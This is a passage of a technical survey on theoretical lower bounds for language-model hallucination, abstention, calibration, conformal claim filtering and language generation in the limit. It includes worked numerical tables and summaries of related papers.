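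where *n* is the number of training documents. With a large training set and vastly more falsehoods than facts, only the share of facts seen once and the miscalibration matter much.

The bound cannot be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that repeats a random known fact half the time and invents a random claim the other half. It is almost perfectly calibrated for the lunch posts, and at most half of its output is false.

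Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They note that developers already train models further after pretraining, which reduces hallucination but worsens calibration.

The bound also depends on the type of fact. Country capitals appear many times in training data, so the bound doesn't imply that a model will make errors about them. For rarer facts, a larger training set may not lower the bound. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

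### Judging answers and giving them

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing giving valid responses with judging whether a response is valid. In the judging task, half the items are valid responses drawn from the training source and half are errors picked at random.

Any language model can act as the judge. If there are |E| possible errors, we accept a response as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Theorem 1, for a model that produces text without a prompt, is

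err ≥ 2*J* − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is how often the model outputs an error, *J* is how often the judge is wrong, and |V| is the number of valid responses.

The remaining term, δ, measures generative miscalibration and is unrelated to the δ in errorless heuristic schemes. It is the difference between how often the model produces a response that the judge accepts and how often the training source does. Theorem 2 extends the result to prompts. It uses the smallest number of errors for any prompt to set the cutoff, and replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by that smallest number of errors.

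Suppose a single prompt asks for a stranger's birthday. The training source always gives the real date, but the model has never seen it. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Both the real date and "I don't know" are valid answers.

| Model's response | Error rate | δ | Lower bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, equally often | 99.7% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Always 1 January, which is wrong | 100% | 1 | Below zero |
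| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 1 | Below zero |

In the top row, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the judge rejects them all, including the real one. The real date makes up half of the test, so *J* is 1/2, and the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 0, or about 99.5%. The other two models both have a δ of 1, but one is always wrong and the other never is. A large δ therefore allows a model to avoid errors but doesn't guarantee that it will.

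The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test includes that error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to *J*.

If the judge rejects valid responses, the model must give each of them a low probability. But if δ is small, the model must produce low-probability responses about as often as the source does. When there are few valid responses, they can account for only a little of the total probability of these responses, and the rest must go to errors.

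### The bound for birthdays

Theorem 3 applies this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Abstentions don't count as answers. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt.

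The proof resembles the diagonal argument, except that the truth is random rather than chosen to defeat the model. The training data contains no information about the birthday of someone it doesn't mention, so we can imagine drawing the date after training. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, the judge will be wrong half the time on average in the part of the test about that person. Therefore 2*J* is at least roughly the share of prompts that have an answer missing from the training data, and sr estimates that share.

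Suppose 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, so sr is 0.2. With 364 wrong dates, 2/min|E| is about 0.005. The table shows how the bound depends on the number of examples.

| Training examples | (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None |

With 100 million examples and a δ of zero, at least 18% of the model's responses are errors. With a million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%, and if sr were 0.1, there would be no guarantee. The bound is also useless when there are few wrong answers to choose from. With ten wrong answers, 2/min|E| is 0.2, which cancels the whole singleton rate.

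The low figure for a million examples probably reflects a cautious proof more than a real chance of having so few errors. Theorem 3 also describes an algorithm that has a δ of exactly zero and, with at least 99% probability, an error rate of at most

sr − sr/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√*N*,

where max|E| is the largest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays, this is about 20.1% with 100 million examples and 21.2% with a million. The upper and lower limits are therefore close together for the larger training set and far apart for the smaller one.

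### What abstention does to the bound

In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Santosh Vempala explained that a model which always says "I don't know" is compatible with the theorem because it is badly calibrated, so δ is large. The theorem requires the sum of err and δ to be at least about sr, so a model can keep err at zero if δ is large enough.

Suppose the training source answers 90% of prompts and says "I don't know" to the other 10%. If a model always abstains, "I don't know" is the only response above the cutoff. The model gives this response 100% of the time and the source gives it 10% of the time, so δ is 0.9, the share of prompts that the source answers. In general, if the source abstains on a share *a* of prompts, δ is 1 − *a*. The singleton rate counts only answered prompts, so it can't exceed δ, apart from chance variation in the sample. The bound therefore allows an error rate of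 zero.

A more useful model can also escape the bound. Suppose the source answers every prompt, and a model gives the stored birthday for anyone in its data and says "I don't know" about everyone else. The model gives each of these responses with a probability of 100%, which is above the cutoff. The source gives the same responses for people in the data, but gives a date whenever the model would say "I don't know." If 20% of prompts are about people who aren't in the data, the source produces the model's responses 80% of the time, so δ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

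The share of prompts about unseen people is close to sr by Turing's method, so δ is about equal to sr for this model, and the lower bound falls to roughly zero. With sr at 0.2 and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.18 − 0.2 = −0.02. The model makes no errors and has a coverage of 80%. If it abstained on only half the unseen people and guessed dates at random for the others, err and δ would each be about 0.1.

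Escaping the bound requires the model to abstain on nearly everything it hasn't seen. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model in Kalai and Vempala's original setting can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration alone. They keep the assumptions that few statements are true and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They prove that any model that gives probability to unseen statements will almost certainly give some to a false one.

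For example, suppose there are a million unseen statements and at most 1,000 of them are facts. If a model sometimes makes unseen statements, the chance that it sometimes makes a false one is at least 99.9%. With 99% probability, at least 90% of the unseen statements it makes will be false. Both bounds hold however badly calibrated the model is. They are a probabilistic counterpart to the theorem about models that must be sound in every world that fits their data.

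The definition of hallucination has to make an exception for "I don't know." Das and Srivastava count any statement the source never produces as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would count as one if the source never produces it. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by always counting text that makes no claim as already observed.

### Why abstentions in the training data are not enough

Theorem 3 in Kalai and colleagues' paper allows for training data with many examples of "I don't know", and the lower bound on hallucination still holds.

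Suppose the source answers birthday questions about little-known people 30% of the time and abstains the other 70%. In the proof of Theorem 3, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that abstains at the same rate. When asked about someone whose birthday it has never seen, the model gives a random date 30% of the time. Nearly all those dates are wrong, whereas the source can give a correct date when it answers.

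The people who wrote the training text said "I don't know" when they didn't know something, but their gaps in knowledge differ from the model's. For example, a daughter who writes her father's obituary knows his birthday, and a model that imitates obituaries will give a date whether or not it has read her father's obituary.

Adding abstentions can raise or lower the singleton rate. Replacing a person's birthday with "I don't know" removes a singleton if the birthday appears once, and creates one if it appears twice and we replace only one of the two. The rate falls to zero if the source never gives the birthdays of people who would otherwise appear only once, but then a model that imitates the source will never give them either.

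### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining aims to reduce cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln *p* over text from the training source, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each piece of text. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to text that occurs in the source. Kalai and colleagues show that a model with a large δ could easily lower its loss.

Suppose that responses above the cutoff make up 70% of a model's output but only 60% of the source's, so δ is 0.1. We multiply the probability of each of those responses by a number *s*, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 100%. Apart from a constant, the loss is now

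−0.6 ln *s* + ln(0.3 + 0.7*s*).

At *s* = 1, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, the same as δ. The loss therefore falls if we make *s* slightly smaller. It is lowest when *s* is about 0.64, which brings the model's 70% down to 60%. If the model can make this adjustment, and training has reached a point where no small adjustment lowers the loss, δ must be close to zero.

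A small δ does not show that a model is good. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has learned nothing, but its δ is zero because no text is above the cutoff.

The argument concerns the loss on new text from the source as well as on the training examples. A model that looks up stored birthdays and otherwise abstains could have zero loss on its training data. But it assigns zero probability to every birthday it hasn't seen, and −ln 0 is infinite, so a single new birthday would make its loss infinite. Pretraining for good predictions of new text therefore discourages this kind of abstention.

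Later training can have a different goal. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers reward the responses they prefer, and they can reward "I don't know" more than a false date. The model then no longer has to produce dates as often as its training text does. Vempala said in his talk that, in principle, training after pretraining could reduce hallucination to zero. The bound doesn't rule out a model that abstains on the right questions, though it doesn't show how to train one.

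### Two kinds of calibration

Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models should not hallucinate and "hence should be poorly calibrated". They are referring to generative calibration, not the more familiar confidence calibration, which compares how sure a model is with how often it is right. Their claim therefore does not mean that a reliable model must be a poor judge of its own knowledge.

The model that looks up stored birthdays can have perfect confidence calibration. Suppose that, along with its response, it reports how likely its best guess is to be right. It reports 100% for a stored birthday and 1 in 365 for a stranger's. Both figures are correct, even though the model has a δ of 0.2 because it abstains on strangers' birthdays.

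Good confidence calibration doesn't prevent hallucination either. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays at random could accurately report 1 in 365 confidence in each guess and still be wrong nearly every time. But that low confidence gives the model the information it needs to abstain.

The 2025 OpenAI paper reproduces often-cited charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. These charts don't measure δ, because they concern the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and Vempala, who reproduce the same charts, point out that this differs from the generative calibration in their theorem.

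Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied confidence calibration for open-ended questions. They sampled many answers to each question and used another language model to group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They treated the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the model's confidence. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on four sets of questions.

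Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions were not, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' good calibration much as Kalai and colleagues explain a small δ. If a base model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by reducing that confidence. To do this, it has to predict, before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give. That is harder if it has to work through a problem first.

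Pretraining therefore tends to produce both kinds of calibration, and later training can damage both. But a developer who wants a model to abstain has to give up only generative calibration.

If a model said "I don't know" in every sample, the method Nakkiran and colleagues use to measure confidence calibration would treat this as the model's answer, with 100% confidence, and mark it wrong. To test whether the model knew how uncertain it was, researchers would need to measure its confidence in the answer it would have given if it had not abstained.

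### Testing the bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how hallucination depends on generative miscalibration and on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They used Kalai and Vempala's bound as a guide and did not check whether the exact inequality held.

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training examples were film records with six parts: an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 more. They controlled how often records appeared in the training data. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which allowed the hallucination rate to stay well below the share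 of facts seen once.

They then kept that share fixed and made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples twice. Counting 312 of the 5,000 examples twice, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect, because the relative frequencies didn't change.

Miao and Kearns also trained four small neural language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with details such as birth date and employer. In one experiment, 27.65% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving slowly.

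The effect depended on the type of model. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to current chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination by 8–10% in the GPT-2 models and made little difference in the T5 models. Repeating examples at both stages didn't help either type. The 40% reduction is therefore weak evidence of how the same method would affect a current chatbot.

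The experiments support the idea that a model can hallucinate less by becoming less calibrated, but they don't test abstention. Miao and Kearns think their models improved because the models concentrated on facts learned with high confidence. They warn that such a model might generate the repeated facts too often.

Das and Srivastava repeated the bigram experiment and then trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews. The share of generated texts that weren't in the training data closely tracked the hallucination rate. But the judges, one human and four language models, only had to decide whether each text could be a review. The experiment therefore measured whether the models produced convincing reviews, not whether they made false claims.

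### When unseen claims are worth a guess

The original bound assumes that a model has no reason to think one unseen claim more likely than another. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) objects that a model could discover almost nothing under this assumption. In chemistry, for example, known materials make some untested formulas much more plausible than others.

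They change the assumption by adding a "frontier" of unseen claims, each with a reasonable chance of being true. If that chance is 20%, a model that makes such claims can expect one discovery for every four hallucinations. If it is 50%, the model can expect one discovery for every hallucination.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On unseen materials from the same database, a higher share led to more correct formulas and more false ones. They counted a formula as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded material, so some of the "false" ones may have been valid alternatives.

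If the model had abstained on every unseen material, it would have avoided all the false formulas but also missed all the correct ones. How much a model loses by abstaining depends on how good its guesses are. With strangers' birthdays, it gives up one correct answer for every 364 false ones it avoids. In a research area where a fifth of its guesses are correct, it gives up one correct answer for every four false ones.

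## What counts as abstaining when the output is free text?

In the proofs, abstaining means giving one particular output, such as Imamura's Abstain. A chatbot can avoid answering in many ways, some of which include claims that can be false. Suppose someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the correct answer is 3 October 1915.

| Kind of reply | Example | Can it be false? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'd rather not answer that" | No, unless it includes a false reason |
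| Claim of ignorance | "I don't know" | Yes, if the model does know |
| Hedge | "Probably 1912" | Yes, if 1912 is not likely given what the model has learned |
| Vaguer answer | "In autumn" | Yes, for a bridge that opened in spring |
| Omitted detail | "It opened in 1915" | The omission can't, but it can mislead |
| Clarifying question | "The road bridge or the railway bridge?" | No, but it can assume something false, such as that there are two bridges |
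| Claim that there is no answer | "No record of the date survives" | Yes, if a record does survive |

"I don't know" is a statement about the model, and one can test it by rephrasing the question or asking for a best guess. If a model says it doesn't know Einstein's birthday but gives 14 March whenever someone asks for a guess, its first reply was false, although Kalai and colleagues would still count it as valid. So a model that always says "I don't know" never gives a false answer but may be saying something false about itself. Replying "I'm not going to answer" would avoid false answers just as well and be more honest.

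A definite answer can also imply a false claim to knowledge. In the 2025 OpenAI paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a lucky correct guess would have falsely implied that the model knew the date. The paper gives only a vaguer answer, that the birthday is in autumn.

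Imamura lists "I do not know", "undetermined" and "could not solve" as ways for a system to abstain. A formal proof can treat all three as the same output, but they mean different things in ordinary language. For example, a sound model has to abstain on the program *G*, although anyone can settle the question by running *G*. The model would be right to say that it could not solve the problem, but wrong to say that nothing can settle the question.

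A hedge is harder to check. A bridge opening in 1915 doesn't refute the answer "Probably 1912", because a probable date can still be wrong. But if a model attaches "probably" to 100 dates and only 30 are right, the word overstates how likely its answers are to be correct.

A vaguer answer gives less detail but is more likely to be right. Someone guessing a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of getting the day right, 1 in 12 for the month and 1 in 4 for the season. An answer of "some time in the year" is certain to be right, but it is no more useful than "I don't know".

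A text can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. "The court convicted her in 2010" will give readers the wrong idea if an appeal court overturned the conviction in 2012.

### Long answers

A long answer contains many claims, and a model may be sure of some and not others. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains any plausible falsehood, which is a demanding standard for a biography.

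Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, ten with a 99% chance of being true and ten with a 90% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99^10 × 0.9^10, or about 32%. If the model leaves out the ten weaker claims, the chance that all the remaining claims are true is about 90%. On average, it omits nine true claims to avoid one false one.

How much it helps to leave out the ten weaker claims depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If the claims all came from one source that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the full biography would have about an 81% chance of being free of errors, and leaving them out would help much less.

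### Filtering claims with a guarantee

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced a way to decide which claims to leave out of a response. They count a response as correct if it follows from a reference, such as the relevant Wikipedia pages. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "in Kentucky" is a correct answer to where he was born. An empty response is also correct, because it claims nothing. This puts vaguer answers, omitted details and complete abstention on one scale of specificity.

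In practice, they have a language model break its response into separate claims, give each one a confidence score and delete every claim below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, they need example responses in which someone has checked every claim. Here is one such response.

| Claim | Confidence score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | No |
| 4 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | No |

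The lowest safe cutoff for this response is just above 0.70. It removes both false claims, but also claim 4, which is true.

Suppose we find the lowest safe cutoff for each of 99 responses, sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest, and use the 90th for all new responses. If a new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the lowest safe cutoff for its response is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order. Our cutoff therefore has a 90% chance of being high enough to remove all the false claims from that response. The same symmetry gave the exam learner's abstention rate.

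The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are. But if the scores were random, false claims would often score high, so the cutoff would have to be very high and the filter would delete nearly everything. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that the method's effectiveness depends critically on the scores.

The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. A filter that is right 90% of the time overall could be right 99% of the time about celebrities and 81% of the time about obscure people, if users asked about both equally often. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for particular groups of prompts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cutoff to each prompt.

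Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. If a model writes that *x* is 3 and therefore *x*² is 9, and the filter removes only the first claim, the second is unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore filters claims together with the ones they depend on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this requires knowing which claims depend on which, and that this information may not be available.

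### How much the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested their method on GPT-4. The share of responses with no incorrect claims rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore's biography prompts, from 78% to 93% on factual questions from NaturalQuestions, and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. In each case, the filter kept most of the claims.

More recent results look much worse. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and the much older Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions. The models could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. With a target of 95%, the filter removed 57% to 89% of the claims in an average response, depending on the model and the questions. It left at least one claim for only 17% to 60% of questions.

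GPT-6 Luna lost the most, on Natural Questions. These are the approximate results for every 100 questions.

| Response | No filter | Filter with a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim supported | 65 | 15 |
| At least one unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| Empty | 0 | 83 |

By the usual way of counting, the filtered system succeeded about 98% of the time, because an empty response contains no unsupported claims. But 83 of those 98 successes were empty. The filter left 33 fewer responses with an unsupported claim and 50 fewer that were fully supported. (An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since the evidence may just be missing.)

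The term "coverage" can hide how much a filter deletes. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) uses it for the share of responses with no false claims left after filtering. A system that deleted every claim would have 100% coverage by this definition, though its coverage would be zero if the term meant the share of questions answered. The paper separately reports the share of claims that the filter keeps.

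Part of the loss in Rehman and Yeh's experiment probably comes from using only 30 responses at a time to set the cutoff. With so few, a 95% target requires the highest of the 30 safe cutoffs, so one unsupported claim with a very high score can force the filter to delete most claims in every other response. Their scores also measure how closely a claim resembles the passages the model found, so a claim with the wrong year can score high when a passage gives the right one. With better scores and more responses, the filter might keep many more claims.

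### Generating text without a question

If nobody has asked a question, a model can write about something else instead of deleting anything or admitting ignorance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study this kind of generation as a game in *Language Generation in the Limit*.

A language here is an infinite set of valid strings. The generator has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly picks one of them. At each step, the adversary reveals a string from that language, in any order as long as every string eventually appears. The generator then has to output a valid string that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. It never sees examples of invalid strings, and nobody tells it whether its own outputs are valid. It succeeds if it makes no more mistakes from some step onwards.

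Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can always work out which language the adversary picked, even for quite simple lists.

A generator can often produce valid output without identifying the correct candidate. Suppose every candidate is a sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers that goes up forever, and the adversary reveals 10 and 16. The spacing could be 1, 2, 3 or 6, but 22, 28 and 34 are valid in every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener's sound learner similarly answers only where all the rules consistent with its data agree.

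Sometimes the remaining candidates have no unseen string in common. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm then relies on the order of the list. It looks for candidates that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits them. The true language eventually meets this condition permanently, because only finitely many candidates come before it. Any of those that doesn't contain the true language is missing one of its strings, and the algorithm can rule that candidate out once the adversary reveals the string.

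From then on, any later candidate that meets the condition lies inside the true language, so all its strings are valid. The algorithm searches further down the list at each step and generates from the last suitable candidate it has found. It makes only a finite number of mistakes, though it can't detect when it has made the last one. A sound model, by contrast, can't make any mistakes.

The algorithm must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. If the valid strings were all the true statements of arithmetic, no program could check this, so the theorem does not get around undecidability.

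### Validity and breadth

The algorithm stays valid by moving to smaller and smaller candidates, which can leave its output with very little variety. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English generator that keeps writing "this generator is good", adding one more "very" each time. It produces endless new, valid sentences but covers almost none of the language. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

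An example in which the candidate languages are sets of numbers shows why a generator might have to do this. One candidate contains all the positive whole numbers. Each of the others contains every power of 10 and some finite set of other numbers. If the adversary has revealed 3, 8 and 20, the language could be all the positive whole numbers, or just 3, 8, 20 and the powers of 10. In both cases 1,000 is valid, but 7 is valid only in the first. However many examples the generator sees, the only unseen numbers certain to be valid are powers of 10.

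Lost variety here corresponds to lost coverage in question answering. A sound model that can't determine whether 7 is valid has to answer "I don't know" when asked, but a generator can avoid the number 7 altogether. Each of its outputs looks fine, so people can detect the gap only by comparing many outputs with everything it could have written.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator can avoid both false outputs and gaps. They look at all the strings a generator could produce after training. It has full breadth if these include every valid string that wasn't in the training data. They prove that no generator can combine validity with full breadth, even in the limit of unlimited training data, if two conditions hold:

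- No algorithm can always work out from examples which candidate language is the true one.
- A program can determine, for any string, whether the trained generator could ever produce it.

The first condition holds for most of the interesting lists of languages. The second holds for any generator that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each, as current language models do. They mainly study training examples drawn at random, but they prove a similar result for examples chosen by an adversary.

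The list with the powers of 10 shows how such a proof can work. The adversary reveals 1, 2, 3 and so on until the generator could output any remaining number, as it eventually must if the language is all the positive whole numbers. The adversary then reveals only powers of 10. The language might contain only these and the numbers already revealed, so the generator must eventually output only powers of 10. Once it does, the adversary goes back to revealing the smallest missing numbers. If this continues forever, the adversary reveals every positive whole number, but the generator keeps narrowing its output and never settles on full breadth.

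Kalavasis and colleagues later removed the second condition in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024). They proved that validity with full breadth is possible exactly when some algorithm can identify the true language from examples. The task is easier for some lists of languages if the generator may miss finitely many strings, but it is still impossible for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human languages.

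Examples of invalid strings remove the obstacle. If the generator eventually receives every string, labeled valid or invalid, it can use the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate misclassifies at least one string, and the label for that string eventually rules it out. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback after pretraining can reduce hallucination without causing mode collapse.

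### How much breadth can a generator keep?

Full breadth is a demanding requirement, and a generator that produced half of a language would be much more useful than one that produced only powers of 10. To measure partial breadth, researchers order the language's strings, for example by importance, and calculate the share of the first *n* that the generator produces before the adversary reveals them. They then take the lowest level that this share keeps returning to as *n* grows.

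The original algorithm can end up with a share of zero. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) gives one that always reaches at least one half. No algorithm can guarantee more if the adversary can react to it, because the adversary can keep revealing the first string that neither side has produced. This would happen even if the generator knew the language from the start, so the limit of one half does not come from having to avoid mistakes.

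For the list with the powers of 10, a simple strategy reaches one half. When the adversary reveals a power of 10, the generator outputs a new power of 10, and when the adversary reveals any other number, the generator outputs the smallest number that neither side has used. If the language is all the positive whole numbers, the generator gets about one number for each one the adversary takes. If the language is a finite set plus the powers of 10, the adversary can reveal only finitely many other numbers, so the generator makes only finitely many mistakes.

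A generator allowed no mistakes would have to output only powers of 10, and its share would fall to zero. In this example, allowing a finite number of mistakes raises the share to one half. This is consistent with the theorem about full breadth, which concerns what a generator could produce if training stopped at a particular moment, not everything it outputs over the whole game.

Cai and colleagues reach one half with a simpler algorithm, which waits longer before it considers more candidates. They also show that a generator making random choices can reach 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, if the adversary must fix the order of its examples in advance.

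A generator with a high overall share can still leave large gaps. Suppose it produces every whole number except those from 2^*k* to 2^*k* + *k*, for every *k*. Its share approaches 100%, although the gaps grow without limit. If nearby numbers stood for related texts, a gap could be an entire topic that the generator never writes about. Kleinberg and Wei prove in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) that for some lists of languages, every generator that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions nearly empty.

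In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (November 2026), Kleinberg and Wei worked out exactly how much local breadth is possible when the strings lie along a line. The best share that a generator can guarantee in every large region ranges from zero to one half, depending on the list and the true language, and a single generator can achieve the best possible result for every language on the list. This is not always possible when strings have two or more coordinates, as they do in the numerical representations that language models use. A generator that does as well as possible on one language may then have to do worse on another, so its designer must choose which to favour.

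Allowing more mistakes doesn't always bring more variety. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator make mistakes forever, as long as they make up no more than a fixed share of its outputs. They consider collections of languages too large to arrange in a numbered list. For some of these, a generator can succeed if up to 10% of its outputs can be wrong, but not if the limit is any lower, and every other percentage above zero has collections like this too. For another collection, a generator can stop making mistakes, but it is guaranteed to produce only a vanishing share of the language, and no amount of hallucination would raise that guarantee.

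## How can a model choose when to abstain, and what does that guarantee?

A model that must never be wrong can answer only when it is certain, and it can rarely be certain about the questions people ask chatbots. A more practical goal is to keep the rate of false answers below a chosen limit. The right rule for when to answer then depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

### The threshold rule

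Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a false answer costs *L* points. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

Abstaining scores zero, so the model should answer when this expression is positive, which happens when *p* is greater than

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

Kalai and colleagues trace such error penalties to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. The table applies the rule to a model that is 80% likely to be right.

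| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 | Abstain |

If the model's probabilities are accurate, each answer it gives has more than a *t* chance of being right. When *L* is 9, fewer than 10% of its answers should therefore be wrong on average. But if a model assigns 95% confidence to a set of answers and only 70% of them are right, it loses an average of 2 points per answer. The rule therefore needs good confidence calibration, which a model can keep even when it loses generative calibration by abstaining.

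As *L* grows, *t* gets closer to 1. Forbidding errors altogether makes *t* equal 1, so a model with even 0.1% doubt about every answer would always have to abstain.

A finite penalty lets a model answer more often. In the exam example, the sound learner had narrowed the pass mark to between 61.2 and 63.1, and abstained on every score in that gap. But if the pass mark is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, someone who scored 63 almost certainly passed. With *L* at 3, the learner should abstain only on the middle half of the gap, from about 61.7 to 62.6.

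### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A test that reports only accuracy sets *L* to 0, so the threshold is zero and guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to responses being correct, provided that there are finitely many plausible responses and at least one, other than an abstention, would get credit. The model must then assign at least one response a nonzero probability of earning a point.

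Giving no credit for abstaining can have a large effect on a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues and Ravikumar both discuss MMLU-style multiple-choice tests, which score this way. Suppose such a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and two models both know 600 of the answers. One abstains on the other 400 and scores 60%. The other guesses at random, gets about 100 more right and scores about 70%. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would drop to about 400 points and the abstaining model would keep its 600. Deducting a third of a point instead would make their scores about equal.

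Choosing the size of the penalty is harder. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false claim about how many people an elevator can carry. Some developers now deduct 1 point, a compromise that suits neither case. Test designers have also usually applied penalties only when scoring the answers, without stating them in the prompt, so the model can't adjust its caution to match.

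Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, the prompt could say that wrong answers lose 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. Under either rule, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The same model can then guess on accuracy tests and abstain when errors are heavily penalized, so developers no longer have to choose between the two. Testing the model with several penalties also shows whether it adjusts to them. In the *Nature* experiments, four frontier models nearly always abstained more when the stated threshold rose.

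An open rubric doesn't settle how cautious a model should be in ordinary conversation, because users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedges such as "I would guess".

### Setting the threshold from data

The threshold rule needs accurate probabilities, which a model may not have. Conformal abstention instead works with any confidence score, however poor. It uses questions with known answers to calculate how high the score must be before the model may answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on Google's Gemini Pro.

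One of the scores measures how consistently the model answers. The method takes the model's most likely answer, samples ten more with some randomness, and prompts the model to judge which of the ten mean the same as the first. The score is the number of matches.

They then run the model on a calibration set of questions with known answers and count how many wrong answers it would still give at each possible cutoff. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and we want to limit wrong answers to 5% of all questions.

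| Matches required | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1)/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 24 | 25% |
| 6 | 80 | 11 | 12% |
| 8 | 68 | 7 | 8% |
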